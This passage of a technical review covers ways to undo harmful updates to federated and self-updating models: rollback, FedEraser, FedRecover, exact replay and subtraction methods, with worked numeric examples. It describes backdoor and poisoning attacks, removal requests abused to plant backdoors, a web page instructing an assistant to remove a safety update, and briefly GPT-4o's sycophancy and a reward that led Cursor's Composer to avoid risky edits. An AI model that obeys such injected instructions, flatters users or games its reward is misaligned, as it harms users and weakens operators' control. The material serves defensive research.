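Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022), in *SIFU*, use a similar running total to handle deletion requests, but with a fixed limit. They want to know how far the current model is from the retrained reference. The server can't measure that distance without retraining, so it calculates an upper estimate:

$$\Psi_n = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} B^{(n-s-1)K}\, d_s$$

Here $d_s$ is the client's effect on the combined update in round $s$, counting from zero, and $K$ is the number of training steps each client takes per round. $B$ describes whether a gap between two models grows or shrinks during one step.

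In the one-weight example, client A raised the first combined update from +0.30 to +0.50 and the second from +0.05 to +0.25, so its effect was 0.20 each time. With $B$ at 1, the formula gives a total of 0.40. The true gap is only 0.30 (1.75 minus the retrained reference of 1.45), because the second round of local training halved the gap left by the first. With $B^K$ at 0.5, the formula gives exactly 0.30.

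For neural networks, the theory requires a $B$ above 1, which makes the estimate grow very quickly. If each step could widen a gap by 1% and clients took five steps per round, the formula would multiply an effect from the first round by about 138 after 100 rounds. Almost any client would exceed the limit early. Fraboni and colleagues therefore set $B$ to 1 in their experiments. They measured the true gap under many training settings and found that the estimate was never below it, but for neural networks this result is only experimental.

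After a deletion request, the server restores the latest version within the limit, adds random noise to every weight to hide what remains of the client's contribution, and continues training without that client. The amount of noise determines the limit. On three of the five datasets, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives a limit of 0.16. The resulting guarantee is weak because it allows an outcome to be about 22,000 times as likely with the client's data as without them, plus a further probability of 1%.

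SIFU needs no log of individual updates. For each client, the server keeps the running total and one version of the model, the last one within that client's limit. Clients can calculate their own effect from the weights they trained and the new global model. For A in the first round, this is 100/900 × |1.50 − 3.30| = 0.20. The method could therefore work alongside secure aggregation for deletion requests. Relying on clients' own calculations would be risky against poisoning, since a malicious client could report a false number.

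SIFU can also underestimate the combined effect of a group of attackers, because it uses the largest of their separate totals when several clients ask for deletion at once. Ten clients with totals of 0.15 each would all be within a limit of 0.16, even if they had pushed the model in the same direction and together moved it by about 1.5.

In tests with 100 clients, the server handled three successive requests, each to delete ten clients. SIFU needed about half as many rounds as retraining from scratch. Its accuracy on the deleted clients' data was slightly higher than a retrained model's, so some of their influence probably remained. Rollback was essential, because when the researchers skipped it and instead added enough noise to the final model to remove the clients' influence, later training often couldn't repair the damage.

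### Small influence and backdoors

Crab and SIFU measure how far a client moved the weights, but a small movement may be enough to plant a backdoor. Jiang and colleagues note that attackers can plant a backdoor within a few rounds and that it can persist for many more rounds, so a version from round 5 could already contain one.

The results are partly reassuring. After recovery with Crab, the trigger worked about 10% of the time. The attack was meant to make the model assign every image with the trigger to class 0, but about 10% of the images belonged there anyway, so a clean model would probably have had a similar rate. However, this was measured after the remaining clients had trained further, so it doesn't show whether the restored version was already clean or the later training gradually removed the backdoor. When the server stored only 30% of rounds instead of 60%, the trigger worked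 nearly 15% of the time.

The researchers also varied $\beta$. Accuracy fell only from 81.33% at 0.1 to 80.48% at 0.3, but was noticeably lower at 0.9. They interpret the drop as a sign that the later versions already contained the backdoor. However, they reported only accuracy for this comparison, which a well-made backdoor leaves intact. The backdoor in their tests was conspicuous because, with half the clients malicious, it cut accuracy on the digits to about half that of the retrained model. A less conspicuous one could remain in a version without affecting any of the numbers they reported.

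Crab's theoretical guarantee doesn't show that the restored version is free of backdoors either. Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between Crab's final model and one retrained by benign clients, but the retraining in their proof starts from the same restored version, not from an untrained model. If that version contains a backdoor, both models inherit it. An operator who knows the trigger should test the restored version before using it. If the operator doesn't know the trigger, the cautious choice is to use a much lower $\beta$ or start from the untrained model.

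### Finding the date in a single lineage

Rollback carries over to a single model that updates itself more directly than the other federated techniques do, because it needs only saved versions, not other contributors. The rules that Crab and SIFU use to choose a version don't carry over, because they compare a round with and without certain clients, and a model that updates itself has no clients.

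The operator can instead search for the date by testing. Once a user reports an input that produces the harmful behaviour, the operator can try that input on the saved versions. If the behaviour never disappears after its first appearance, the operator can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes at most seven tests for 100 versions. If the behaviour comes and goes, the operator has to test every version. A federated server that keeps only combined models could search in the same way.

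This search finds when the behaviour became visible, which may be later than its cause. If the twelfth update made the fortieth harmful, as in the earlier example, restoring version 39 would leave the cause in place. Returning to version 11 would remove it, but would also undo another 28 updates. A log of where the training data came from would help the operator decide how far back to go.

Fan and colleagues avoided most of this loss because each edit in their experiments replaced the previous one instead of building on it. If the edit from session 8 had turned out harmful, they could have restored the edit from session 2 without losing anything else. A lineage meant to accumulate knowledge would need some compromise, such as starting each month's updates from a version the operator has tested thoroughly.

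### What must go back with the weights

An assistant's behaviour also depends on its memory, tools and settings. Lonkar advises operators to treat rollback as a recovery procedure to test in advance, and lists what they may need to restore: a snapshot of the memory, the earlier versions of tools, and the settings that route requests. If an update changed the format of the memory, the older version may not be able to read it.

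The ChatGPT case shows why memory matters in a rollback. OpenAI had seen that users' saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that they increased it broadly. Its account of the rollback covers the model but not any memories that ChatGPT saved over that weekend.

A model that trains itself may also have an *optimizer state* to restore. Many optimizers, the algorithms that compute the weight changes at each training step, keep a running record of recent changes and carry part of it into the next step. Suppose the one-weight model's optimizer repeats 90% of its previous change, and the last change before rollback was +0.05. If the operator restores the weight but not this record, the next changes will be +0.045, +0.0405 and so on, adding up to 0.45, even if the new data alone would leave the weight unchanged. If each night's training starts with a fresh optimizer,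 the operator has no optimizer state to restore.

Stored training data can cause the same problem. If the owner of a MetaClaw assistant restored Monday's weights but left Tuesday's records in the training buffer, the next run would train on work done by the version the owner had just removed. Even harmless-looking text can pass on a trait, so it is safer to restore Monday's written instructions and records too.

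Lonkar stresses that rollback can't reverse actions such as changes to someone else's records, and that operators need separate procedures to compensate for them. A refund can make up for a mistaken payment, but no procedure can unsend a confidential email. Lonkar therefore recommends identifying irreversible actions before an update goes into use and controlling them more strictly, for example by requiring human approval. Similarly, OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o but could not undo any decisions users had made on the withdrawn version's advice.

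### When the same input comes back

The restored model may meet the same input and make the same harmful update again. In the one-weight model, if the operator restores the weight to 1.00 and the model trains again on data that favour 5.60, the weight always returns to 3.30.

Recurrence in real self-updating models is an inference from how they work, and it may not happen every time. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the same original weights led to quite different edits in different sessions, but the rules also differed between some sessions, and the researchers weren't testing for recurrence.

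After an attack, a federated server can exclude the malicious client before it resumes training. The operator of a lineage has to remove the cause another way, such as by blocking a web page, correcting a reward or adding a test. Restoring older weights of Cursor's Composer, for example, would have left in place the reward that led it to put off risky edits. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process so that it could catch the fault in later versions before users did.

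## Removing one past update by recalibrating the later ones

Rollback discards every good update made after the harmful one. Recalibration is meant to keep those updates by correcting them for forward coupling, the dependence of each update on earlier ones.

### Forward coupling in a two-client case

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. In every round, two clients each propose moving it halfway to their own target, and the server averages the proposals. The sound client's target is 1 and the harmful client's target is 4.

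| Round | Weight at the start | Sound client | Harmful client | Average | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +2 | +1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −0.125 | +1.375 | +0.625 | 1.875 |

In round 2 the sound client proposes a decrease because the harmful client has already raised the weight above 1. Without the harmful client, the sound client would have proposed +0.5 and then +0.25, so the retrained reference is 0.75.

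Two simple repairs do not produce this value. The server could subtract the harmful client's stored contributions, which are half of each of its proposals and total 1.6875, leaving 0.1875. It could instead start again from 0 and reapply only the sound client's stored updates, +0.5 and −0.125, which gives 0.375. Both results still include the sound client's correction for the harmful client's influence, even though that influence has been removed. Subtraction also leaves the sound client's proposals at half strength, as if a second client were still taking part.

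Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021) described forward coupling and designed FedEraser to deal with it. Their paper, *Federated Unlearning*, is older than the survey of the same name.

### FedEraser: stored sizes, new directions

FedEraser takes the size of each update from the server's log and its direction from a short new training run. It begins with the original untrained model and works through the stored rounds in order:

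1. The server sends the model rebuilt so far to the remaining clients, and each client trains it briefly on its own data.
2. The server rescales each client's new update to the length of that client's stored update from the same round.
3. The server averages the rescaled updates, weighted by amount of data.
4. The server adds the average to the rebuilt model and moves on to the next stored round.

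The rescaling formula is

$$\widetilde{U}_k = \|U_k\|\,\frac{\widehat{U}_k}{\|\widehat{U}_k\|}$$

Here $U_k$ is the stored update from client $k$, $\widehat{U}_k$ is the new one, and $\widetilde{U}_k$ is the recalibrated one. In the first round the server can reapply the stored updates unchanged, because the removed client had no influence on the starting model.

In the two-client case, the server reapplies +0.5. In round 2, the sound client trains briefly from 0.5, and its new update points towards 1. The stored update had a length of 0.125, so the server adds 0.125 and ends at 0.625. This is closer to 0.75 than the result of either simple repair. The direction is right, but the step is half as long as it should be because its length comes from the poisoned run.

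A stronger attack makes this error much larger. If the malicious client's target is 40, the weight rises to 10.25 in round 1, and the honest client responds with an update of −4.625. FedEraser changes that update to +4.625 and ends at 5.125, although the retrained reference is still 0.75. So a malicious client can distort the recovery through the honest clients' stored updates, even after the server has deleted everything the malicious client sent.

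Liu, Ma and colleagues expected FedEraser to be four times as fast as retraining. The new training runs take half as many local passes as the original ones, and the server stores updates from only every second round, so each change doubles the speed. The measured speed-up was between 3.4 and 4.8 times. By skipping rounds, the server also applies fewer updates. In the two-client case, it would have only round 1 and would stop at 0.5.

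FedEraser was tested with 20 clients on census records, shopping histories, handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy differed from a retrained model's by 0.61 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 40.8% when the stored updates were reapplied without recalibration.

The researchers looked for traces of the removed client using *membership inference*, an attack meant to determine whether a model was trained on a particular record. They measured its success with the F1 score, which is 1 when the attack identifies every training record and no others. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.951 against the original model and 0.629 against FedEraser's, slightly lower than against the retrained model. On the census records, it was 0.714 against the original model and 0.563 against FedEraser's, compared with 0.571 against the retrained model.

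These results are good, but the removed client was an ordinary one, so they don't show how well FedEraser works when an attack has inflated the sizes of the stored updates. Storing fewer rounds also seemed to leave more of the client's influence in the model. When the server kept every tenth round instead of every round, accuracy on the removed client's census records rose from 83.8% to 84.4%, while accuracy on test data fell slightly. The CIFAR-10 results are also inconsistent. Accuracy was 56.2% in the main comparison, but in a separate test it was 32.4% with 5 clients and declined as the number of clients grew to 25.

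FedEraser still needs the remaining clients to take part in nearly every stored round. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) classifies it as a kind of retraining that uses the lengths of stored updates to speed up the process.

### FedRecover: estimating what the clients would have sent

FedRecover estimates each update's direction as well as its size, so it can leave the clients alone in most rounds. In the set-up Cao and colleagues used, each client sends a gradient computed from one small batch of data, and the server moves the model in the opposite direction. To estimate the gradient a client would have sent, the server corrects the stored one:

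$$\hat{g}_t = \bar{g}_t + \tilde{H}_t\,(\hat{w}_t - \bar{w}_t)$$

Here $\bar{g}_t$ is the client's stored gradient from round $t$, $\bar{w}_t$ is the original global model in that round, and $\hat{w}_t$ is the rebuilt global model. $\tilde{H}_t$ approximates the *Hessian*, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change.

In the two-client case, the sound client's gradient is half the distance between the weight and 1, so it is 0.125 at the original weight of 1.25. The Hessian is 0.5, because the gradient changes by 0.5 for each unit the weight moves. After round 1 the rebuilt weight is 0.5, which is 0.75 below the original. The estimated gradient is therefore 0.125 + 0.5 × (−0.75) = −0.25. The server raises the weight by 0.25 to 0.75, which exactly matches the retrained reference.

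The estimate is exact because the client's error is a quadratic function of the weight, so its gradient changes at a constant rate. For the same reason, FedRecover would still reach 0.75 if the harmful client's target were 40.

In a neural network the rate isn't constant, and the Hessian of a model with a million weights has a trillion entries. FedRecover therefore uses *L-BFGS*, an algorithm that estimates the product of the Hessian and the model difference without constructing the matrix. L-BFGS needs two measurements from each of a few earlier rounds: the difference between the rebuilt and original models, and the difference between the client's exact and stored gradients.

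With a single weight, one pair is enough. Suppose the server asks the sound client for its exact gradient in round 2 and receives −0.25. The weights differ by −0.75 and the gradients by −0.375, so the server can calculate that the Hessian is 0.5. If the original training had a third round, the sound client's stored gradient at 1.875 would be 0.4375. The server could then estimate the gradient at 0.75 without asking anyone:

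$$0.4375 + 0.5 \times (0.75 - 1.875) = -0.125$$

This moves the weight to 0.875, as retraining would.

Cao and colleagues keep two pairs for each client. In a model with a million weights, two pairs describe how the gradient changes in only a few directions, and L-BFGS assumes a single shared rate of change for all the others. To limit the resulting errors, the server asks for exact gradients in four situations:

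| Correction | When clients compute exact gradients | Error without it, digits | Error without it, shopping histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 20 rounds | Method cannot run | Method cannot run |
| Periodic correction | Every 10th round after that | 37% | 35% |
| Abnormality fixing | When an estimate contains an unusually large value | 26% | 14% |
| Final tuning | Last 5 rounds | 9% | 18% |

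With all four corrections, the error rate after recovery from an attack on general accuracy was 7% on the digits and 13% on the shopping histories. Training on the digits took 2,000 rounds, and the fixed schedule requires exact gradients in about 222 of them. That saves each client about 89% of its work, before any abnormality fixing.

### The error bound and what it assumes

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the rebuilt model can be from a retrained one:

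$$\|\hat{w}_t - w_t\| \le q^t\,\|\hat{w}_0 - w_0\| + \frac{1-q^t}{1-q}\,\eta M, \qquad q = \sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$$

Here $w_t$ is the retrained model in round $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $M$ is the largest error in any estimated gradient. Each round multiplies the existing gap by at most $q$ and adds a new error of at most $\eta M$. In the two-client case, $\eta$ is 1 and $\mu$ is 0.5. If both models start from the same weight, the gap never exceeds about 3.4 times $M$.

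The proof assumes that each client's loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction and so has a single lowest point. The losses of neural networks generally don't have this property, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for them. The proof also assumes plain averaging and a server that has found every malicious client. The limit doesn't get tighter when clients send exact gradients more often, so the evidence that the corrections help comes from the experiments.

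### FedRecover in experiments

In the experiment with 40 malicious clients out of 100, the attackers trained on images of handwritten digits with a white patch in one corner, labelled those images as 0, and multiplied their updates by ten. FedRecover reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%, with an error rate of 7%. Full retraining gave the same success and error rates, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of that work on average.

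Reapplying the honest clients' stored updates unchanged produced a model little better than random guessing. The same approach had done better in the FedEraser tests, reaching 91.3% accuracy on shopping histories. The attack is a likely reason for the difference, because honest clients had spent 2,000 rounds compensating for the damage and their stored updates included that compensation. In the example with a target of 40, reapplying the stored updates gives −4.125.

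The estimated rounds contribute useful training. When the researchers kept the scheduled exact rounds but left out the estimated ones, the error rate was 61%, compared with 7% for the full method, which required almost the same amount of work from clients.

The low backdoor rate is better evidence that poisoning was removed than that a client's information was deleted. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) points out that backdoor data typically conflict with the other clients' data, so ordinary further training helps remove their effect. A method can pass a backdoor test and still leave behind information that overlaps with the other clients' data.

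These experiments also used small networks and one batch of data per client in each round. In ordinary FedAvg, a client's update combines many gradients computed at different weights. The correction formula would probably be less accurate for such updates, and for training with an optimizer that stores information from past steps.

### When the server removes the wrong clients

Because detection methods make mistakes, Cao and colleagues tested lists of detected attackers that missed up to half of the real ones, and lists that wrongly included up to half of the honest clients. Attackers who escaped detection kept attacking whenever the server requested an exact gradient from them.

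FedRecover's error rate stayed close to that of retraining, except when the server used plain averaging and missed at least 40% of the attackers. But the retrained models also included the missed attackers, so a similar error rate doesn't show that the attack's effects were removed. The rule for combining updates probably provided much of the protection against missed attackers. These tests had 20 attackers, and the trimmed mean dropped the 20 highest and 20 lowest values, enough to exclude any attackers that detection had missed.

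In another test, the undetected attackers enlarged their updates to make up for the ones the server had removed. The backdoor still rarely worked, and the error rate rose slightly.

Wrongly removing honest clients also did little harm, probably because others among the 100 clients had similar images. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, warn that removing a client with rare data can have a disproportionate effect. For example, if only one agent in a fleet works in mazes, removing it after a false accusation could make the fleet lose most of what it has learned about mazes.

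### Later methods

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) applies FedRecover's estimates to short stretches of training. The server checks for malicious clients in windows of ten rounds. If it finds any, it rebuilds that window from stored history, using exact updates in the first two and last two rounds and at regular intervals in between.

According to the abstract, recovery takes at least 20 times less computation than retraining. But in the timed tests on handwritten digits, recovery took 0.81 to 2.49 minutes and retraining took 3.05 to 3.20, a saving of 20% to 74%. Clients saved 11% to 38% of their rounds, far less than with FedRecover, partly because the start and end of each window use up four rounds out of ten. Quick detection leaves fewer later updates to correct, which would also be useful for a self-updating model.

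Other methods aim to reduce what the server needs to see or store. *PDLRecover* (2025) works without a central server and protects the stored models with *secret sharing*, which splits each value into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. The approximate Hessian calculation is linear in a way that lets participants work with the pieces. *Federated Learning and Unlearning for Recommendation with Personalized Data Sharing* (2026) describes an earlier method, FRU, in which each client stores its own most important past gradients. Either method might suit operators who don't want individual updates in a central log.

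*FedTrident* (2026), a system for classifying road conditions, stores only a running total of each client's updates and subtracts a malicious client's average contribution. Each global model affects later training, as the paper notes, but a running total isn't enough to recalibrate individual rounds. In the two-client case, subtraction alone gave 0.1875 instead of 0.75.

Comparisons between these methods need care. *FedUHB* (2024), for instance, compares a new method with a version of FedRecover that lacks periodic correction. Cao and colleagues had found that FedRecover's error rate on digits rises from 7% to 37% without this correction, so the comparison doesn't show how the complete FedRecover performs.

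### Removal without an update log

Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, remove a client without any stored updates. The departing client reverses its own training by changing the weights to increase the error on its data. Since the error can grow without limit, the client could easily ruin the model this way. It therefore has to stay within a fixed distance of a reference model, the average of the other clients' latest models:

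$$w_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(N w^T - w_i^{T-1}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of clients, $w^T$ is the final global model, and $w_i^{T-1}$ is the departing client's last model. In the two-client case with equal weights, the harmful client's last model was 2.625, so the reference is 2 × 1.875 − 2.625 = 1.125. The remaining clients then train the result for a few rounds. In the researchers' tests on small images, this needed 5 to 24 times less communication than retraining.

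The departing client can calculate the reference, so the server doesn't need to see individual updates. That makes the method attractive for deletion requests, but an attacker has no reason to cooperate. Later rounds can also bring back what the client removed, which *FedCARE* (2026) calls unintended relearning.

### Tests on language models

There seems to be no published test of FedEraser or FedRecover on a language model. Researchers studying federated removal for such models have mostly used methods that start from the data to be forgotten instead of stored updates.

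*Oblivionis* (2025) combines federated training of Llama models with standard algorithms for making a language model forget chosen material. The experiments trained only LoRA adapters and used 30 clients, with 10% taking part in each round. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses adapters, on the grounds that the knowledge to remove is usually a small part of what the model has learned. In *FIRM* (2026), the server merges adapters from different clients, some meant to remove knowledge and others to preserve it.

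These methods could help an operator who still has the harmful training text. Their experiments don't test whether an approximate Hessian can correct a long series of updates to a model with billions of weights. *Priority-Aware Learning-Unlearning Correction for Dynamic Decentralized LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that devices that hold only their current adapters have difficulty meeting the requirements of existing removal methods.

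Memory alone may not rule out FedRecover for one large model. Two pairs of measurements are four vectors, each as large as the model. They take up 64 GB for a model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, but only 320 MB for an 80 MB adapter. It is unknown whether the estimates would be accurate enough.

### Removal requests as an attack

A removal method gives clients another way to change the model, which an attacker can exploit. If a third client with a target of −2 joins the two-client case, the proposals in round 1 are +0.5, +2 and −1, which average +0.5. In round 2 they are +0.25, +1.75 and −1.25, which average +0.25. The weight ends at 0.75, the same as if the sound client had trained alone.

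The third client then asks the server to delete its contribution. Perfect retraining without that client gives 1.875, the poisoned result from the original example, so correctly honouring the request triggers an attack that was hidden until then.

*FedMUA* (2025) describes an earlier attack outside federated learning that exploited removal requests. The attacker added poisoned examples along with camouflage that hid their effect, then requested removal of the camouflage. *FedMUA* itself uses malicious removal requests for targeted attacks on federated models. *BadFU* (2025) uses removal to plant a backdoor, and tests the attack against full retraining and approximate methods including FedEraser and SIFU. More accurate removal does not prevent this attack, because the attacker relies on the server to reproduce the model without the camouflage.

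Ng and colleagues describe simpler abuses, such as asking the server to delete data from a class the model needs, or sending poisoned updates during a removal. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) proposes UnlearnGuard, a defence that predicts clients' updates from stored history using the same kind of estimate as FedRecover.

Outside federated learning, *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) examines requests to remove data that the model never trained on. Such requests reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.6% when the attacker had full access to the model, and to 8.5% without that access. Most of the checks the researchers tried couldn't detect well-disguised requests without also interfering with valid ones. FedEraser and FedRecover are probably less vulnerable to this attack, because they remove a client's stored updates and don't use data submitted with the request.

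A self-updating model needs similar protection if it can request removals. Suppose the thirtieth update taught an assistant to recognise a scam, and a malicious web page later instructs the assistant to have that update removed. The operator should control removals separately from the model and test each rebuilt version as carefully as a new update.

### Recalibration in a fleet

A fleet whose updates are merged could use either method much as ordinary federated clients do. If one copy sends a harmful update, the others can compute new updates from the rebuilt model, provided they kept their data and the server kept their past updates. In Fed-SE, some of the stored attempts would come from agents that the harmful update had already changed, so those attempts would need checking first. Fed-SE also has only five agents, far fewer than the 20 or 100 clients in the recovery experiments.

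Copies that combine shared layers with personal ones need a further adjustment. In *pFedUL* (2026), the server changes the shared layers to remove a client, and each remaining client then retrains its personal layers to fit. One or two passes over the client's own data restored performance to within about 1% of the earlier level. This suggests that a server could repair the layers shared by many personal assistants and let each copy readjust, although the experiments did not use self-updating models.

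### Recalibration in a single lineage

In a single lineage, the operator can keep every update before the harmful one and correct only those that came after. Suppose a one-weight model starts at 0 and each night moves halfway to that night's target. The targets are 1, 4 and 1, and the second night's update is harmful.

| Night | Target | Update | New weight | Update without night 2 | New weight without night 2 |
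|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | +1.75 | 2.25 | Omitted | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.625 | 1.625 | +0.25 | 0.75 |

Subtracting the second update from the final weight gives −0.125. FedRecover's formula gives the correct 0.75 if the operator knows that the Hessian is 0.5. A federated server would learn the Hessian by asking a client for an exact gradient, but a lineage has no clients, so the operator has to compute the gradient from the third night's data, if those were logged, or from fresh data that resemble them.

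An operator with a complete log of the training data could repeat all the later training, so recalibration would only save computation. That saving matters more in federated learning, where retraining takes up other people's devices. In a lineage, recalibration would be more valuable if some of the data were missing. For example, an operator who kept the data from every tenth night could compute exact gradients for those nights and estimate the others, much as FedRecover does. Nobody appears to have tried this on a self-updating model.

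As with FLDetector's predictions, the estimates may be less reliable for a model that updates itself, because its training data change. If an assistant trains on legal documents one night and computer code another, the way its gradient changed on the first night may be a poor guide to how it would change on the second. Fresh data help only if they cover the same material as the updates being corrected.

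The method also requires that the harmful update did not influence the data used for later updates. Recalibration corrects for different starting weights, but not for text that the assistant wrote after the harmful update.

If too few suitable data remain, the operator could leave the later updates alone and continue training the current model on trusted examples. Cao and colleagues tried this on a poisoned digit classifier. They needed about 1,000 clean images to match FedRecover, and the method did worse with fewer images or a different mix of digits. An operator who kept the harmful text could also reverse the training on it, as the departing client does in Halimi and colleagues' method. An earlier version of the model would serve as the reference. Both ideas would need testing on a language model, because results from small image classifiers are weak evidence about side effects on its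 other abilities.

If an operator removes the twelfth update and later the fortieth, the second removal starts from a model that already contains errors from the first. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) analyses this problem for methods that use the Hessian. It finds that one correction step per deletion can be enough, even when the deletions add up to a fixed fraction of the training data, provided that the process starts from an unpublished version of the model without added noise. But the result covers generalised linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks. An operator who keeps the original log could avoid the problem by restarting from the version before the twelfth update and leaving out both updates.

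Training every update from the same version of the model would avoid forward coupling through the weights. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) used this design to train 50 separate adapters for Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. Each adapter removed different material. Merging all 50 gave identical results in the original order, in reverse and in random order.

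The operator of a self-updating model could likewise train every night's adapter from one fixed version. To remove a harmful night, the operator would leave out its adapter and merge the others again, without recalibration. However, each night's training could not build on what the model learned the night before. Earlier nights would also still influence later adapters if the merged model wrote the training text for them.

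## Repeating the training without the harmful data, and showing that its effect is gone

Replay repeats the recorded training without the harmful data, so unlike recalibration, it doesn't rely on estimates. If every later example came from outside the model, nothing from the removed data can reach the new version. A self-updating model may have written some of those examples itself, though, and replaying them can bring back the effects of the harmful update.

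### Exact replay from a recipe log

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale* (revised in 2026), tested replay on language models with a very compact recipe log. Training works through the examples in small groups called *microbatches*, and the optimizer changes the weights once after every few microbatches. For each microbatch, the log stores 32 bytes:

| Content | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Short code for the list of examples | 8 |
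| Random seed | 8 |
| Learning rate | 4 |
| Number of the training step | 4 |
| Number of examples | 2 |
| Marker for the end of a step | 2 |
| Code that reveals damage to the record | 4 |

A separate manifest lists the example identifiers in order. For a training run on Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, the records took 0.65 MB and the manifest 3.45 MB. One saved version of the model with its optimizer state took 11.1 GB, so saved versions use most of the storage.

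To remove a set of examples, the program does the following:

1. It finds the first training step that used any of them and loads the latest version saved before that step.
2. It makes a copy of the training data without them.
3. It repeats the recorded steps. Wherever the manifest lists a removed example, the program inserts a blank one with a weight of zero.

The blanks keep the other examples in their original places. The program adds up the examples' contributions instead of averaging them. Suppose four examples contribute 1, 2, 3 and 6 to an update. Blanking the last one reduces the sum from 12 to 6 and leaves the other three contributions unchanged. With averaging, each of those three would count for a third of the update instead of a quarter. If a step contains only blanks, the program skips it, because the optimizer could otherwise change the weights even without new data.

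Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run that used the same blanks but read from the original data. On Pythia 2.8B, with a random 5% of the examples removed, all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the two models were identical, and so was the optimizer state. The match was also exact on Llama 3.2 1B with 400 of 4,000 examples removed, and on a smaller Pythia model with four different patterns of removal. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both without making their results differ.

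Exact replay also requires choosing what "training without these data" means. On the smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X also tried closing the gaps by moving the remaining examples up into new microbatches. This produced different weights from the same examples. Both results are legitimate, so the operator has to choose which kind of retraining to use as the reference before claiming an exact match.

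All these runs used a single GPU and fixed software versions. Large models train on many GPUs, which introduces further variation in the order of calculations, and Abdullah X hasn't shown that replay stays exact across many GPUs. The experiments also handled only one removal per log. A developer can't create the log after training, so a model trained without one can't be replayed this way.

Replay can take almost as long as the original training. On Pythia 2.8B it took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The removed examples were scattered, and the first one appeared almost at the start. If $m$ removed examples lie at random positions in a long run, the share of the training to repeat is on average about

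$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

For one example this is half the run, and for 20 examples it is 95%.

A single lineage will often be an easier case. If one night's update is harmful, an operator who saves every version can restart from the one just before it. If update 12 of 100 is harmful, the operator repeats the 88 nights after it. But if the harmful text came from a website that the model read on 20 random nights, the figure of 95% applies again. The restriction to one GPU may matter less here, since a small nightly adapter could well be trained on one.

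### Subtracting an update instead

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a faster method. According to Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, the developer records the weight change that each piece of data causes during training, and later subtracts the changes caused by unwanted data. This requires no new training, but it uses a lot of storage. For the Pythia 2.8B run, logging the weight change at each of the 1,266 steps would take about 7 TB at 2 bytes per weight, compared with 4.1 MB for the recipe log.

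Subtraction also fails to account for forward coupling. In the three-night example from the previous section, it gave −0.125 instead of the correct 0.75. Thudi and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, arguing that the removed data still influenced decisions that shaped the rest of the model.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, developed a method called MSA, which needs no log of updates. It uses the older versions that developers save anyway. The operator takes a version from before the unwanted data, trains it on those data alone, and subtracts a multiple of the resulting change from the current model:

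$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model, $\theta_0$ is the old version, $\theta_1$ is the old version after training on the unwanted data, and $\alpha$ is a number the operator chooses. The operator can also add a multiple of a second change, computed from data the model should keep.

In the three-night example, the version from night 1 has a weight of 0.5. Training it on the harmful target of 4 moves the weight to 2.25, a change of +1.75. The current weight is 1.625. With $\alpha$ at 1, MSA gives −0.125, the same result as plain subtraction. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it gives exactly 0.75, because the third night had halved the effect of the second. In a real model, the operator doesn't know the right $\alpha$ in advance and has to look for it by testing.

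The experiment most relevant to poisoning used RESTOR, a collection of documents with false information about well-known people and other subjects. Training on them made two language models worse at answering 1,051 questions about these subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the best result for each model from five other removal methods:

| Model | Never trained on false documents | Trained on them | After MSA | After the best other method |
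|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8 | 44.3 | 64.0 | 49.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49.8 | 37.6 | 47.8 | 40.3 |

MSA recovered most of the lost accuracy in both cases. With an OLMo version about 3.5 trillion tokens older, the score was still 45.7, which is encouraging for an operator who saves versions only occasionally.

The results on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictional authors, were more mixed. The researchers removed a tenth of the authors from OLMo and had GPT-4o judge the answers. After MSA with the most recent suitable version, the model no longer gave the true answer to 84% of questions about the removed authors. But only 42% of its answers matched those of a model that had never read about them. The best version of MSA reached 45%, which the paper's table lists as 100% because it shows scores relative to the best method tested. The score on questions about the other authors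 fell from 94% to 82%. Another method, RMU, made the model forget more, but only 8% of the model's answers matched because it often refused to answer.

Rezaei and colleagues also tested removal after further training, which is closer to the situation in a lineage. They trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. MSA worked about as well as in the earlier tests when it used a version saved before TOFU, but worse when it used one saved after, so the operator still has to know roughly when the harmful data arrived. The web text was also the same whether or not the model had trained on TOFU, while a self-updating model's later training text might depend on whether it had trained on the harmful data.

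### Separate adapters

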